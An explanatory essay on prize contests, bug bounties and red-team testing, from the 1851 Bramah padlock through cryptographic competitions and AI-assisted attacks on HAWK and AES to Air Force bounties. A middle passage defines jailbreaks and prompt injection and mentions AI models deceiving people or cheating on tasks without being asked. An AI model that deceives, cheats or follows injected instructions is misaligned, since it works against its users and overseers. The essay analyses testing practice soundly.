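# Prize contests and crowd-sourced adversarial testing: the record in safety-critical engineering and its bearing on frontier AI models

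## What counts as a prize contest or a crowd-sourced test?

In engineering and computer security, a prize contest offers money to anyone who can make a named system fail under set rules. A crowd-sourced test gives a similar job to many outsiders at once and usually pays them for each flaw they report. Organisations run both to find flaws early and to advertise, since a system that has survived a public attack looks safe. They have tested locks, ciphers, aircraft systems, voting machines and AI models this way.

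### The lock in the window

For decades the London locksmiths Bramah & Co. kept a padlock in their shop window in Piccadilly, with a notice promising 200 guineas (£210) to anyone who could make an instrument that would pick or open it. In 1851 the offer was taken up by Alfred Charles Hobbs, an American locksmith who had come to the Great Exhibition to represent the New York lock-makers Day & Newell. Three arbitrators oversaw the attempt. They sealed the padlock between boards so that Hobbs could work only through its keyhole, had the key sealed up, and gave him thirty days alone with the lock.

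Hobbs began on 24 July. A quarrel over whether the firm could inspect the lock held him up until 16 August. On 23 August he showed two of the arbitrators the open padlock, after fifty-one hours of work spread over sixteen days. On 30 August the arbitrators tried the original key, which still turned, so Hobbs had not broken the mechanism. They awarded him the money on 2 September, and Bramah & Co. paid under protest.

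The start of the challenge is harder to date than its end. Popular accounts put it at 1790, but the firm said in 1853 that the padlock was nearly forty years old, so either the window held another lock first or one of the dates is wrong. The sources also disagree on how many people had tried before Hobbs. Churchill (2015), in *The spectacle of security*, a history of Victorian lock-picking contests, found one earlier challenger, an unidentified mechanic who failed after a week in 1817. Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, says the lock stood there "without an experiment having been attempted". The padlock's long reputation therefore rested on at most about a week of recorded effort. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier objects to such contests partly because they involve too little skilled effort.

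Every test of this kind has a target, a scope, a criterion for success and a reward. The dispute after the award involved all four.

The target is the thing under attack. When Bramah & Co. took the padlock apart, they reported that it was worse than the locks they were then selling, with iron sliders instead of steel ones, a keyhole three times too large and a barrel about half the proper length. The firm had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, Hobbs had beaten an old and badly made specimen, and it was debatable how far his success counted against the current product. Hobbs used the same defence three years later, in 1854, when John Goater, the foreman of the rival lock-makers Chubb & Son, picked one of his locks. Hobbs answered that it was a cheap model for drawers and tills.

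The scope is the set of systems and methods of attack that the rules allow. Hobbs could attack a lock only through the keyhole, whereas burglars could use whatever worked. In the Cornhill burglary of 1865, a gang left the lock of a London jeweller's safe alone and hammered metal wedges into the frame until they could wrench the door open. Price, himself a safe-maker, examined thirty-six recent safe-breakings at about that time and found only two in which the thieves had picked the lock. Churchill argues that the contests had kept security firms preoccupied with locks while they neglected the safes around them. The rules also tested the lock itself far more harshly than a burglary would, because they gave Hobbs exclusive use of it for days with a tool left fixed in the keyhole.

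Organisers sometimes have a good reason to keep the scope narrow, because the testing itself can do harm. After two rival firms tried gunpowder on each other's safes at Burnley in 1860, an explosion in an obsolete safe fatally injured a spectator.

The success test is the rule or the judge that decides whether an attack worked. For the Bramah padlock, arbitrators judged the attack and tried the original key afterwards to check for damage. Bramah & Co. complained that nobody had watched Hobbs work, and that the arbitrators had waited a day before trying the key, which gave him time to repair any damage. But the firm had agreed to the arbitrators, and it paid. Chubb & Son had not agreed to any test or judge when Hobbs opened one of its locks in twenty-five minutes in July 1851, in front of eleven witnesses, and it was still writing to the press about it in 1890.

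The 200-guinea prize was probably the smaller part of what Hobbs stood to gain. He worked for a competitor, and beating the most famous lock in London made him a celebrity. The advertised sum can therefore be a poor guide to how hard people will try. In 1837 the lock-maker Thomas Parsons offered 1,000 guineas, five times Bramah's prize. Somebody, presumably Charles Chubb, wrote on a surviving copy of the poster that the attempt was not worth anyone's while because people would not buy Parsons's locks.

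### Five kinds of test

The Bramah challenge was a cracking contest, a type of contest that offers a fixed prize for breaking one named system within set rules. The modern record includes cracking contests and four other arrangements.

In a cryptographic competition, designers submit ciphers or similar schemes to a public process, and anyone, including the designers, can attack the entries before the organiser chooses one as a standard. The contest is between designs, so breaking a rival's entry improves a designer's own chances.

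A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, with the amount usually depending on how serious the flaw is. Magazinius, Mellegård and Olsson (2021), in *What We Know About Bug Bounty Programs*, trace the idea to 1983, when Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle for bugs in its VRTX operating system. Netscape, Google and Facebook followed, and later the US Department of Defense, General Motors and Tesla. Many organisations now run their bounties through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which list the programmes and pass on the reports. According to Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, such platforms had over 200 publicly listed programmes by July 2019, and those on HackerOne had found tens of thousands of vulnerabilities since 2013.

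An invited crowd test works much like a bounty or a contest, except that the organiser picks the outsiders and often fixes the dates. A red team is a group that the organiser hires to attack a system and pays for its time, whatever it finds.

| Type of test | Who may enter | What the organiser pays for | What the organiser usually publishes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cracking contest | Anyone who accepts the rules | A break that meets the success test | The rules and any winner; seldom the failed attempts |
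| Cryptographic competition | Any team with a design; anyone may attack the entries | Often nothing directly; the winner's design becomes the standard | The designs, the attacks and the reasons for the choice |
| Bug bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | Each valid finding, usually by severity | The rules and often the price list; only some of the reports |
| Invited crowd test | Outsiders whom the organiser selects | Valid findings, a fee for taking part, or both | Often totals only, sometimes nothing |
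| Salaried red team | Staff or contractors | Working time | A summary, if anything |

The table describes typical cases, and real programmes mix the types. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *Supporting Data-driven Software Development Life-cycles with Bug Bounty Programmes*, Walshe classes bug bounties as crowdsourced vulnerability discovery, along with vulnerability disclosure programmes, which invite reports but promise no money, though a successful reporter may get a gift or a place in a "hall of fame". Walshe also stresses that a programme's scope matters legally. An outsider who probes a company's system may be breaking an anti-hacking law such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so some organisers publish a "safe harbor" that explicitly permits good-faith research. Testers therefore have a strong reason to avoid anything the safe harbor doesn't cover.

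The method of payment affects the evidence as well as the testers. An organiser who pays for time knows roughly how many hours went into a search, while one who pays only for results sees the reports that arrive and may not know how many people looked and found nothing.

### Findings and null results

A finding is a reported flaw, with enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. By that definition, Hobbs may not have given Bramah & Co. a finding when he collected his money. The notice in the window required an instrument but not a report. In October 1851 the firm wrote to a newspaper that it still could not open the lock with the knowledge Hobbs had given it, and that it was offering another 200 guineas to watch somebody do it. By then the *Illustrated London News* had printed an account of his method, with drawings of the tools. A cracking contest can clearly succeed without showing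 the owner what to fix, which is one reason organizers of bug bounties ask for a written report.

A finding is valid if the organiser confirms that it is real and within the rules. This gives the organiser a conflict of interest, because rejecting a report saves it the reward money and some embarrassment. Bramah & Co. had left the decision on validity to the arbitrators.

A duplicate is a valid finding that someone else had already reported. In the 1854 dispute, Hobbs called the lock a cheap model and also said that he had publicized and corrected its flaw before Goater picked it. If that was true, a modern bounty program would probably have marked Goater's success as a duplicate and paid him nothing.

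Severity is how much harm a flaw could do if somebody used it. Organisers usually grade it from low to critical, often using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public scale from 0 to 10. The grade should depend on what an attacker would need as well as on what the attacker could get. The Great Exhibition's jury on locks made this point about a lock that took fifty-one undisturbed hours to pick, longer than a burglar could expect to have. It doubted whether picking a lock "under conditions which ordinarily could scarcely ever" arise proved the lock insecure.

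A null result is a test that ends without a valid finding or a claimed prize. The 1817 attempt on the Bramah padlock was one, and an attempt in 1851 was another, slightly more informative one. Hobbs offered £200 to anyone who could pick the bank lock he had brought from New York. A locksmith named Garbutt, who had once worked for Bramah, saw the lock in pieces, took away a smaller one to practise on, had thirty days with the sealed lock and returned it unopened. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Parautoptic lock, exhibited at the 1851 Great Exhibition* notes many attempts on the example shown there and no record that anyone picked it. Garbutt's is only one man's failure, but it is better evidence than an unclaimed prize in a window because the challenger's name, the help he had and the time allowed are all on record.

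### Security and safety

Security is protection against someone trying to cause a failure. Safety is protection against harmful failure from any cause, including wear, bad weather, design mistakes, tired operators and attackers. A system can do well on one and badly on the other. In 1852 a writer in *Fraser's Magazine* suggested that the complicated American lock was likely to break down and jam, perhaps on the money door of a bank. Nobody had offered a prize for finding that out, and Garbutt's thirty days did not test for it, since a lock that jams is, if anything, harder to pick.

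Most contests pay people to make something go wrong on purpose, so they sample the failures that a clever person can provoke. They don't measure how often a part fails in ordinary use, which engineers estimate by counting failures over hours of operation. A weakness that lets an attacker feed false readings to a control system may also let a broken sensor do so, so security findings can be useful for safety too. But a contest that finds no weaknesses provides little evidence about how safe the system is in ordinary use.

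The distinction also applies to AI. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests and often add external filters. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help it was supposed to refuse, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that works across a set of forbidden requests. Prompt injection is an attack on AI agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. The attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent reads, and the agent then acts against its user or operator.

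Organisers often summarise such attacks by the attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts. A low rate can be misleading because an attacker may try many times. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Interpreting a rate therefore requires knowing how many attempts a real attacker could make.

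Jailbreaks and prompt injection are security problems because both need an attacker. A model can also behave harmfully without an attacker asking it to, for example by deceiving someone or cheating on a task. This unprompted misbehaviour is a safety problem, and the usual contest rules suit it poorly because they reward a person for causing a failure.

### The gap in the evidence

Published research on bug bounties contains little about systems whose failure can kill people. In June 2018 Magazinius and colleagues searched four academic databases for work on bounties and vulnerability disclosure. They narrowed 2,457 results to 72 papers: 44 used empirical data, 26 were purely theoretical and two were literature reviews. The empirical papers drew on 28 datasets, most often public collections such as the vulnerability records of CERT, a computer-security response organisation, and the listings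 on HackerOne. Researchers mostly chose data they could easily download. Magazinius and colleagues knew of no academic publication on a bounty programme for a safety-critical system, and they asked for data from companies that make such systems.

That search is now more than eight years old. It also covered only academic publishing, so it could not have found reports by governments and companies. It supports a claim about the research literature up to 2018, but doesn't show that nobody had run such programmes, and the paper mentions bounties at two car-makers.

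More academic searching would also not fill the gaps in data on the programmes themselves. For his thesis, Walshe gathered the public rules of disclosure and bounty programmes as they stood in April 2022. Of 3,390 programmes that organisations hosted themselves, only 555 yielded useful data. He could not see most private programmes, which admit testers by invitation, or say how many there were.

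## What have prizes and open competitions found in cryptography?

Cryptographers usually publish both their designs and their attacks, so their results are much easier to count than those of the private bounty programmes that Walshe could not see. A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, and cryptanalysis means defeating ciphers and related schemes. Organisers have invited cryptanalysis through graded puzzles, prizes for the best analysis and competitions between designs. The puzzles mostly measured how much effort it took to carry out attacks that specialists already knew. In the competitions, analysts found new flaws, which affected about half the entries in the best-studied one.

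### Puzzles of graded difficulty

In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA, an encryption scheme that Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had just devised. Anyone who can split a large public number into its two prime factors can read the RSA messages encrypted with it. The column printed a 129-digit number, a message encrypted with it and an offer of $100 for decrypting the message. Rivest estimated that factoring the number would take 40 quadrillion years. Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland finished factoring it in April 1994, after eight months of work on about 1,600 computers lent by some 600 volunteers.

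Faster computers explain only part of that error. The volunteers who solved the $100 puzzle also used a much better factoring method, the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance had developed outside the contest and published in the early 1980s as a piece of number theory.

RSA Laboratories, the research arm of the company that sold the scheme, turned the idea into a standing contest in March 1991, with a list of numbers to factor, from 100 digits upwards. In 2001 it added a list of eight numbers with fixed prizes, from $10,000 for one of 576 bits (174 decimal digits) to $200,000 for one of 2,048 bits. A group around Jens Franke at the University of Bonn won the $10,000 in December 2003 and another $20,000 for a 640-bit number in November 2005. RSA Laboratories closed the contest in 2007 and withdrew the remaining prizes, but people kept factoring the numbers. In December 2009 an international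 team factored the 768-bit number, which had once carried a $50,000 prize. The work would have taken a single processor core of the time about 2,000 years, and the team estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder. In February 2020 another team factored an 829-bit number from the original list.

All these solvers used methods that had already been published. From 1996 the record-setters used the number field sieve, which grew out of an idea John Pollard circulated in 1988. They improved the software a good deal, and their results gave users measurements they needed of the computing work required to break each key length. When a team factored a 512-bit number in August 1999, many commercial websites still relied on keys of that size.

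The puzzles were also unusually easy to judge. Anyone could check a claimed solution by multiplying the two factors together, so the contest needed no arbitrators and led to no dispute like the one over the Bramah padlock.

In January 1997 the parent company, RSA Data Security, began a similar series on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the cipher the US government had adopted twenty years earlier. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. The company published an encrypted message with a known opening and offered $10,000 for the key. Contestants tried keys until one produced readable text.

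| Puzzle | Who found the key | Solved | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DES Challenge I | DESCHALL, a group of internet volunteers | June 1997 | 140 days after the puzzle's release |
| DES Challenge II-1 | distributed.net, a volunteer network | February 1998 | 39 days |
| DES Challenge II-2 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, with a purpose-built machine | July 1998 | 56 hours |
| DES Challenge III | distributed.net and the Foundation together | January 1999 | 22 hours 15 minutes |

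A single solving time is a rough measurement because it depends partly on luck. A search covers half the keys on average, but DESCHALL found the right one after about a quarter of them, and the February 1998 search had to try most of them. The trend is still clear, and by the last round the company would pay the full $10,000 only for an answer within 24 hours.

The prize revealed no new weakness in DES. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had argued in 1977 that a $20 million machine could search all the keys in about a day, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation confirmed their reasoning with a machine that cost less than $250,000. The main discoveries about the inner structure of DES also came before the prize. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis around 1990, and Mitsuru Matsui published linear cryptanalysis in 1993. Both can recover a DES key with less computation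 than trying every key, provided the attacker can collect an enormous number of messages with their encryptions.

I think the demonstrations still mattered more than another estimate on paper would have. Officials could dispute calculations of what such a machine would cost until someone built one in July 1998.

### Paying for the best analysis

Despite his doubts about cracking contests, Bruce Schneier ran a contest of his own on different terms. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) called for designs for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) to replace DES. Schneier and his colleagues entered a cipher named Twofish and offered $10,000 for attacks on it during the first round of evaluation.

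Schneier's *Announcement* offered $8,000 for the best cryptanalysis of Twofish published by anyone outside the design team, and $2,000 for the runner-up. It stressed that there was "no ciphertext to decrypt, and no key to find". An entry had to contain a significant new result that the team had not already published, and if none did, nobody would be paid. Entries were due by NIST's deadline for first-round comments and had to follow NIST's format, so the prize paid for evidence that NIST could use directly in its competition.

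Fauzan Mirza and Sean Murphy won the Twofish contest with the paper *An Observation on the Key Schedule of Twofish*, according to Schneier on Security's *$10,000 Twofish Cryptanalysis Contest*. A cipher's key schedule expands the user's key into the many subkeys used at each step. Ideally, these subkeys would all occur equally often, but the paper showed that some of Twofish's do not. This gave an attacker no way to read a message, and NIST made Twofish one of its five finalists in August 1999.

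This would be a low-severity finding in a bug bounty. But if Schneier had offered the same $10,000 for recovering a key, he would almost certainly have kept his money and learned nothing. Paying for partial progress gave the designers a specific property to examine and gave later attackers a place to start. The drawback is that "best" and "significant" are matters of judgement, and the designers of Twofish were the judges and had the final decision.

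### Competitions between designs

NIST offered no prize money for AES and relied largely on the rivalry between the teams. At the first AES conference in August 1998, Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher named Magenta, and six cryptographers in the audience wrote up an attack on it before the conference ended. Four of them, including Schneier, belonged to teams with rival entries. NIST started with fifteen designs and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

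NIST used the same model on a larger scale for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand attacks by a large quantum computer that could break RSA. It called for designs in 2016 and accepted 69 into the first round at the end of 2017. Bernstein (2023) traced what had happened to all 69 by 1 November 2023 in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*.

Bernstein defined "broken" narrowly. He counted an entry as broken only if the smallest version its designers submitted in round 1 is known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key (AES-128). NIST had set the strength of AES-128 as the minimum, and estimated that finding an AES-128 key takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary operations. Bernstein ignored software flaws and attacks that work only on later revisions of an entry. If the literature left it unclear how many operations an attack needs, he counted the entry as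 unbroken.

| Group of round-1 entries | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share | Broken by an attack that someone demonstrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All entries | 69 | 33 | 48% | 20 |
| Unbroken at the end of round 1 | 48 | 12 | 25% | 6 |
| Picked by NIST for round 2 | 28 | 10 | 36% | 4 |
| Unbroken, but dropped by NIST | 20 | 2 | 10% | 2 |

Attackers broke 21 entries during round 1, some almost immediately. They forged WalnutDSA signatures in under a second, recovered an Edon-K secret in less than a minute and broke the smallest version of DAGS in 20 minutes. In 13 of the 33 cases, the break is an estimate of the computation an attack would need, not a demonstrated attack, and a few are borderline. For example, EMBLEM counts as broken because its estimated strength is 7 bits below the AES-128 threshold.

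Some later breaks were just as complete. After LUOV survived round 1, a team forged a signature for a slightly smaller version in under 210 minutes. Rainbow had become a finalist by the time Ward Beullens showed in 2022 that a standard laptop could recover a key in 53 hours on average. Motivated expert rivals had studied both schemes for a year or more without finding these attacks.

The designs NIST kept failed more often than the whole group of survivors (36% against 25%), even though NIST had said that security was its most important criterion. If NIST had drawn 28 of the 48 survivors at random, it could have expected to pick seven of the twelve that later failed. It picked ten. Bernstein calculates that a random choice would do this badly less than one time in a hundred.

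That calculation treats every failure as independent, and Bernstein warns that they were not. Four of the ten, LAKE, LOCKER, Ouroboros-R and RQC, rested on closely related mathematics, and the same paper broke them all. LEDAkem and LEDApkc shared another attack. Counting each attack once reduces NIST's ten failures to six, which is weak evidence for any conclusion about its judgement.

Bernstein considers two explanations that could both be true. NIST may have favoured fast designs, which may be weaker. NIST's choice may also have drawn attackers to the designs it kept. In that case, the 10% for the dropped designs partly reflects neglect by attackers, much as the Bramah padlock's long reputation did.

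None of the 33 breaks in Bernstein's figures came from a quantum attack, although quantum computers were the reason for the project. An attacker could break an entry using fewer than about 2¹²⁸ ordinary operations or about 2⁶⁴ quantum ones. For almost every entry, the best known attacks were closer to the first threshold, so he suspects that the rules discouraged work on quantum attacks.

He helped design several entries, including Classic McEliece and NTRU Prime, took part in breaking others, and had pressed NIST for its internal documents under the Freedom of Information Act, so he is not a neutral observer. But he names the attack behind each classification, so readers can check the count. He also cautions repeatedly that unbroken entries may be breakable, so the 48% figure includes only known failures and probably underestimates the true share.

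### The fall of SIKE

One of the ten was SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key over a public line. It is the only one of the ten linked to a substantial cash prize. David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying key exchange in 2011, and the SIKE team included several Microsoft researchers.

The scheme uses isogenies, a kind of map between elliptic curves. Each side follows a secret path of these maps from a common starting curve and publishes the curve where it ends up. Each also publishes where its secret map sends certain points, so that both sides can compute the same shared secret. Cryptographers knew that these extra points revealed some information. Christophe Petit had shown in 2017 that they could be used to break the scheme for some unusual parameters, but SIKE's parameters seemed safe.

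In 2021 Microsoft offered $5,000 for solving a small instance of SIKE built on a 182-bit prime and $50,000 for one built on a 217-bit prime. The smallest version that the SIKE team was then proposing for real use had a 434-bit prime. Aleksei Udovenko and Giuseppe Vitto solved the 182-bit puzzle within months, but the 217-bit puzzle stayed open. They used a well-known type of attack that builds partial paths from both ends and looks for a match, which took less than ten years of processor-core time and 256 terabytes of storage. Like the RSA and DES puzzles, the 182-bit puzzle measured the computing resources needed for an attack that the designers had allowed for.

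On 5 July 2022 NIST announced the first post-quantum schemes it would standardise, and kept SIKE and three others for a fourth round of study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that broke SIKE. They used Ernst Kani's 1997 theorem about surfaces formed from pairs of elliptic curves, together with the published points, to test guesses about the secret path. An attacker who can check each guess can recover the whole path step by step.

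Their program solved the $50,000 puzzle in minutes. It broke the 434-bit version in about an hour on a single processor core, and Bernstein notes that a later version of the program needed about ten minutes. Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale found a similar attack independently. Within a year, Decru and Sabrina Kunzweiler could break SIKEp751, a much larger version, in 11 seconds.

Microsoft paid Castryck and Decru the $50,000 prize, but the circumstances suggest that the money was not their main reason for breaking SIKE. They needed only to solve a puzzle half the size of the real scheme to win, yet they produced a general attack based on a theorem from pure mathematics. Maino and Martindale developed nearly the same attack, although there was no second prize. Breaking a fourth-round candidate also does a great deal for an academic cryptographer's reputation. The prize may still have drawn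 somebody's attention to SIKE in the first place.

The timing was awkward for NIST, but the competition had worked in the sense that the break came before any standard was issued. Google and Cloudflare had already tried SIKE on live web traffic in 2019, but they had paired it with a conventional method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

### An AI model as the attacker

NIST opened a further competition for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. According to NIST, designers submitted 50 schemes in June 2023, and it accepted 40 and kept 14 for a second round. In December 2025, Liu asked cryptographers on NIST's behalf to keep attacking these schemes (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*). On 14 May 2026, NIST announced that nine schemes, including HAWK, had advanced to the third round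 (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*).

Eleven weeks later the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, developed with the help of its model Claude Mythos Preview. In *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, Straznickas and Weis (2026) disclose that most of the paper's mathematical discoveries were AI-assisted, and that they mainly directed, organised and verified the work.

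HAWK's secret key, B, is a set of short vectors that generates a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key, Q, gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them but not their directions. An attacker who finds any other set with the same lengths and angles can sign messages as if he held the original key.

Human researchers had already done part of the work. Van Gent and Pulles, in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025), proved that anyone who knew an extra symmetry of the lattice could cut the problem to half its size or less. Pulles is one of HAWK's designers. The two had not found a symmetry that worked against HAWK. NIST's report on the second round had encouraged people to study this part of the scheme.

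The attack by Straznickas and Weis supplies one, in three steps:

1. From the public key alone, the attacker computes a second lattice with n dimensions, where the original has 2n. One of its shortest vectors is built from the secret key and encodes the missing symmetry.
2. The attacker finds the shortest vectors of this lattice with a known algorithm whose hardest step works in n/2 + 1 dimensions.
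3. The attacker picks out the right vector and uses the method of van Gent and Pulles to turn it into a working key.

The work needed to find shortest vectors grows exponentially with the dimension. For HAWK-512, where n is 512, the hardest step now takes place in 257 dimensions, against 452 in the designers' estimate of the best attack. This lowers the estimated number of operations needed to recover a key from 2¹⁵⁰ to at most 2¹⁰⁸. For the larger HAWK-1024, the estimate falls from 2²⁸⁸ to at most 2¹⁸². Both attacks remain far from practical, and Straznickas and Weis did not attempt HAWK-512. The designers had also published a small version, HAWK-256, as a target, for the same purpose as the RSA puzzles. Straznickas and Weis recovered two of its keys in a few hours each on a 96-core server, and their solution, unlike those to the RSA puzzles, revealed a new flaw.

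Anthropic told the HAWK team about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. According to a company newsletter, *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), HAWK was publicly withdrawn about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST now lists the scheme as withdrawn by its submitters. The damage seems limited to HAWK and its close relatives, because the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that HAWK adds to its lattice problem and does not affect the general problem (*Beyond LWE*, 2026).

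Anthropic's second result concerns AES-128, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much security margin the full cipher has. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on seven rounds that runs 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best of its type. The model found a way to avoid guessing one byte of the key, which saves a factor of 256, and then found shortcuts to offset the extra computation this requires.

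The improvement does not make the attack practical, because the attacker must still obtain the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which nobody could ever do. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), a commentary on a post-quantum security site, notes that this requirement dominates the total work, so the faster computation leaves the total unchanged. A variant that trades data against time lowers the total from 2⁹⁹ to about 2⁹⁶, a factor of six or seven. The full ten-round cipher is unaffected.

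This kind of search used to require one of a small number of specialists, but other people can now do it. The person who directed the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography, and mostly gave advice on project management. The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. Anthropic estimates that each of the two results cost roughly $100,000 in computing charges, ten times the total Twofish prize money. That is a lot for a graduate student but very little for a company or a government.

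According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, Hengyi Luo posted a separate attack on HAWK in the same month, weaker than Anthropic's, which he attributed to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with minimal human guidance. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, 2026), which does not announce any help from AI, claims a much stronger attack. The computation required would grow only polynomially with the key size, if four unproven assumptions from number theory hold.

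The ability to check attacks may now be scarcer than the ability to find them. Anyone can check a recovered HAWK key by signing a message with it and seeing whether the official software accepts the signature. Nobody can run the AES attack, and although the model produced it in about a week, two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. On NIST's public mailing list, Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with machine-checkable proofs or working demonstrations on scaled-down targets.

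Two successes are also limited evidence, because Anthropic sells the model, chose which results to publish, and has not said how many ciphers its researchers tried without success. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of test problems that Anthropic built with academic partners, includes a signature scheme named AIMer that human cryptanalysts had recently attacked with a new algebraic technique. No model reproduced that technique, however large its budget, and all of them used a more elementary attack instead.

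*AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that, on the same benchmark, a model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme, and built a working attack from it. The error had been in a public document since 2017. KINDI was one of the 20 unbroken designs that NIST dropped after round 1. If the attack meets Bernstein's definition of a break, his count of failures in that group rises from two to three.

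## What have outside testers found in aircraft and satellites?

Cryptographers can publish what they find because they mostly attack designs that nobody relies on yet, but outsiders who test aircraft usually work on equipment already in service. These testers often sign non-disclosure agreements, and the equipment's owner decides what to make public. US Air Force bounties have found several hundred flaws in websites and office systems, and a few invited groups have attacked equipment that flies. The best-documented case is a research programme called HACMS, in which professional attackers repeatedly tested the same helicopter between 2013 and 2017.

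### A box from the F-15

In August 2019 seven testers spent two days in a Las Vegas hotel suite attacking the Trusted Aircraft Information Download Station, a metal box that collects data from an F-15 fighter's cameras and sensors in flight. The security company Synack brought them there under a contract with the Defense Digital Service, a technology team inside the Pentagon. Marks reported in *Hackers just found serious vulnerabilities in a U.S. military fighter jet* (2019) that outside researchers had never before had physical access to the system. The testers fed it malware and used pliers and screwdrivers to take apart five of the boxes, which cost about $20,000 each. Taking them apart let the testers imitate an enemy who had infiltrated the supply chain and knew the components well.

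The testers found many flaws, which an attacker could have used to shut the station down completely. According to Marks, the station gathers data, and he doesn't report that the testers could reach the jet's controls, although he calls the station a vital flight system.

The most useful result was the discovery that some earlier repairs had failed. The same group had attacked the system in November 2018 without touching the hardware, and the Air Force had then tried to fix the flaws they found. In Las Vegas the testers got in again through "the back doors they already knew were open", according to Will Roper, then the Air Force's head of acquisition. One round of testing could not have revealed the failed repairs. The Defense Digital Service had run about a dozen tests of sensitive systems by then, but this was the first system it had offered to testers twice.

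Many of the results have stayed private. Thomson (2019), in *US military swoops into DEF CON seeking a few good hackers*, reports 22 flaws from the November round but places them in the aircraft's operating system, so it is unclear how many were in the download station. Neither journalist says how many new flaws were found in August, how severe they were, how many repairs had failed or what the testers were paid. Marks got the results in a private briefing from Roper, who wanted to open more weapons to outside testers and so had a reason to stress how bad the results were.

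Roper hoped to give testers access to every digital system in a military plane the following year. He also told Marks that in some cases the manufacturer owns the software in an Air Force system and refuses to let anyone else test it, an obstacle that money would not remove.

### Bounties on the ground

The Air Force has been more open about its bounties on ground and office systems. The first, Hack the Air Force, covered public-facing systems and paid from $100 to $5,000 per report. Its top earner was a 17-year-old with 30 valid reports, according to International Business Times. A second round lasted 20 days, according to Dissent's *Hack the Air Force 2.0 uncovers over 100 vulnerabilities* (2018). A third covered applications that the Air Force had recently moved to a cloud and offered at least $5,000 for a critical flaw. Air Force Reserve Command announced that people from 191 countries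 could take part.

The other two programmes in the table below admitted only selected testers. FCW's *USAF pays out $123K in 3-month bug bounty contest* (2019) covers a test of the Common Computing Environment, the Air Force's cloud platform. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Friendly “White Hat” Hacking Aims to Strengthen Logistics IT Systems* describes a test of REMIS, the Air Force's main database for aircraft maintenance.

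| Programme | Target | Testers | Flaws | Total paid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hack the Air Force | Public-facing systems | 272 | Over 200 | Over $130,000 |
| Hack the Air Force 2.0 | Federal computer systems | Not stated | 106 | $103,883 |
| Common Computing Environment | Cloud platform | About 50 | 54 | $123,000 |
| REMIS | Maintenance database | 73 | 12 | Not stated |

The cloud test ran from 18 March to 21 June 2019. The organisers had screened the testers, whose number comes from FedScoop's *Bug bounty finds 54 flaws in Air Force’s new cloud system*. The testers examined source code, two commercial clouds, the network login and a web portal, and they tried to trick the support desk. The most serious flaws let them take on roles or settings they had not been assigned. Cunningham and Thomas, who described the test on the Air Force's behalf, say that testers checked every repair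 afterwards. The same step had exposed the failures in the F-15 equipment.

These results provide very little evidence about flight safety. An Air Force spokesperson told FCW that the cloud test had raised confidence in the service's "security architecture", which is a fair claim about a cloud platform but has no bearing on whether an aircraft is safe to fly.

REMIS comes closest. Its testers started with an authorised user's access, to see what damage a rogue insider could do, and the programme office and its contractor fixed 11 of the 12 flaws at once. A false maintenance record could conceivably put an unfit aircraft into the air, but the base describes the flaws only as having "varying severities", so outsiders cannot tell whether any would have allowed that. Unlike most bounty organisers, the base does publish the hours spent, which came to more than 1,700, or about 140 for each flaw.

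### A helicopter with verified software

In 2012 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, started the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme to find out whether formally verified software could resist attack. Formal verification means specifying exactly what a program should do and then writing a computer-checkable proof that the code does it. The researchers worked on ground vehicles, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

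DARPA also paid a red team from Draper Laboratory, the testing firm Assured Information Security and Oxford University. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the testers had six weeks with the vehicles, all the documentation and the source code. DARPA ruled out attacks on the hardware and, at first, any attack that required touching the vehicle. DARPA cared most about remote attacks because an enemy could use them against many vehicles at once.

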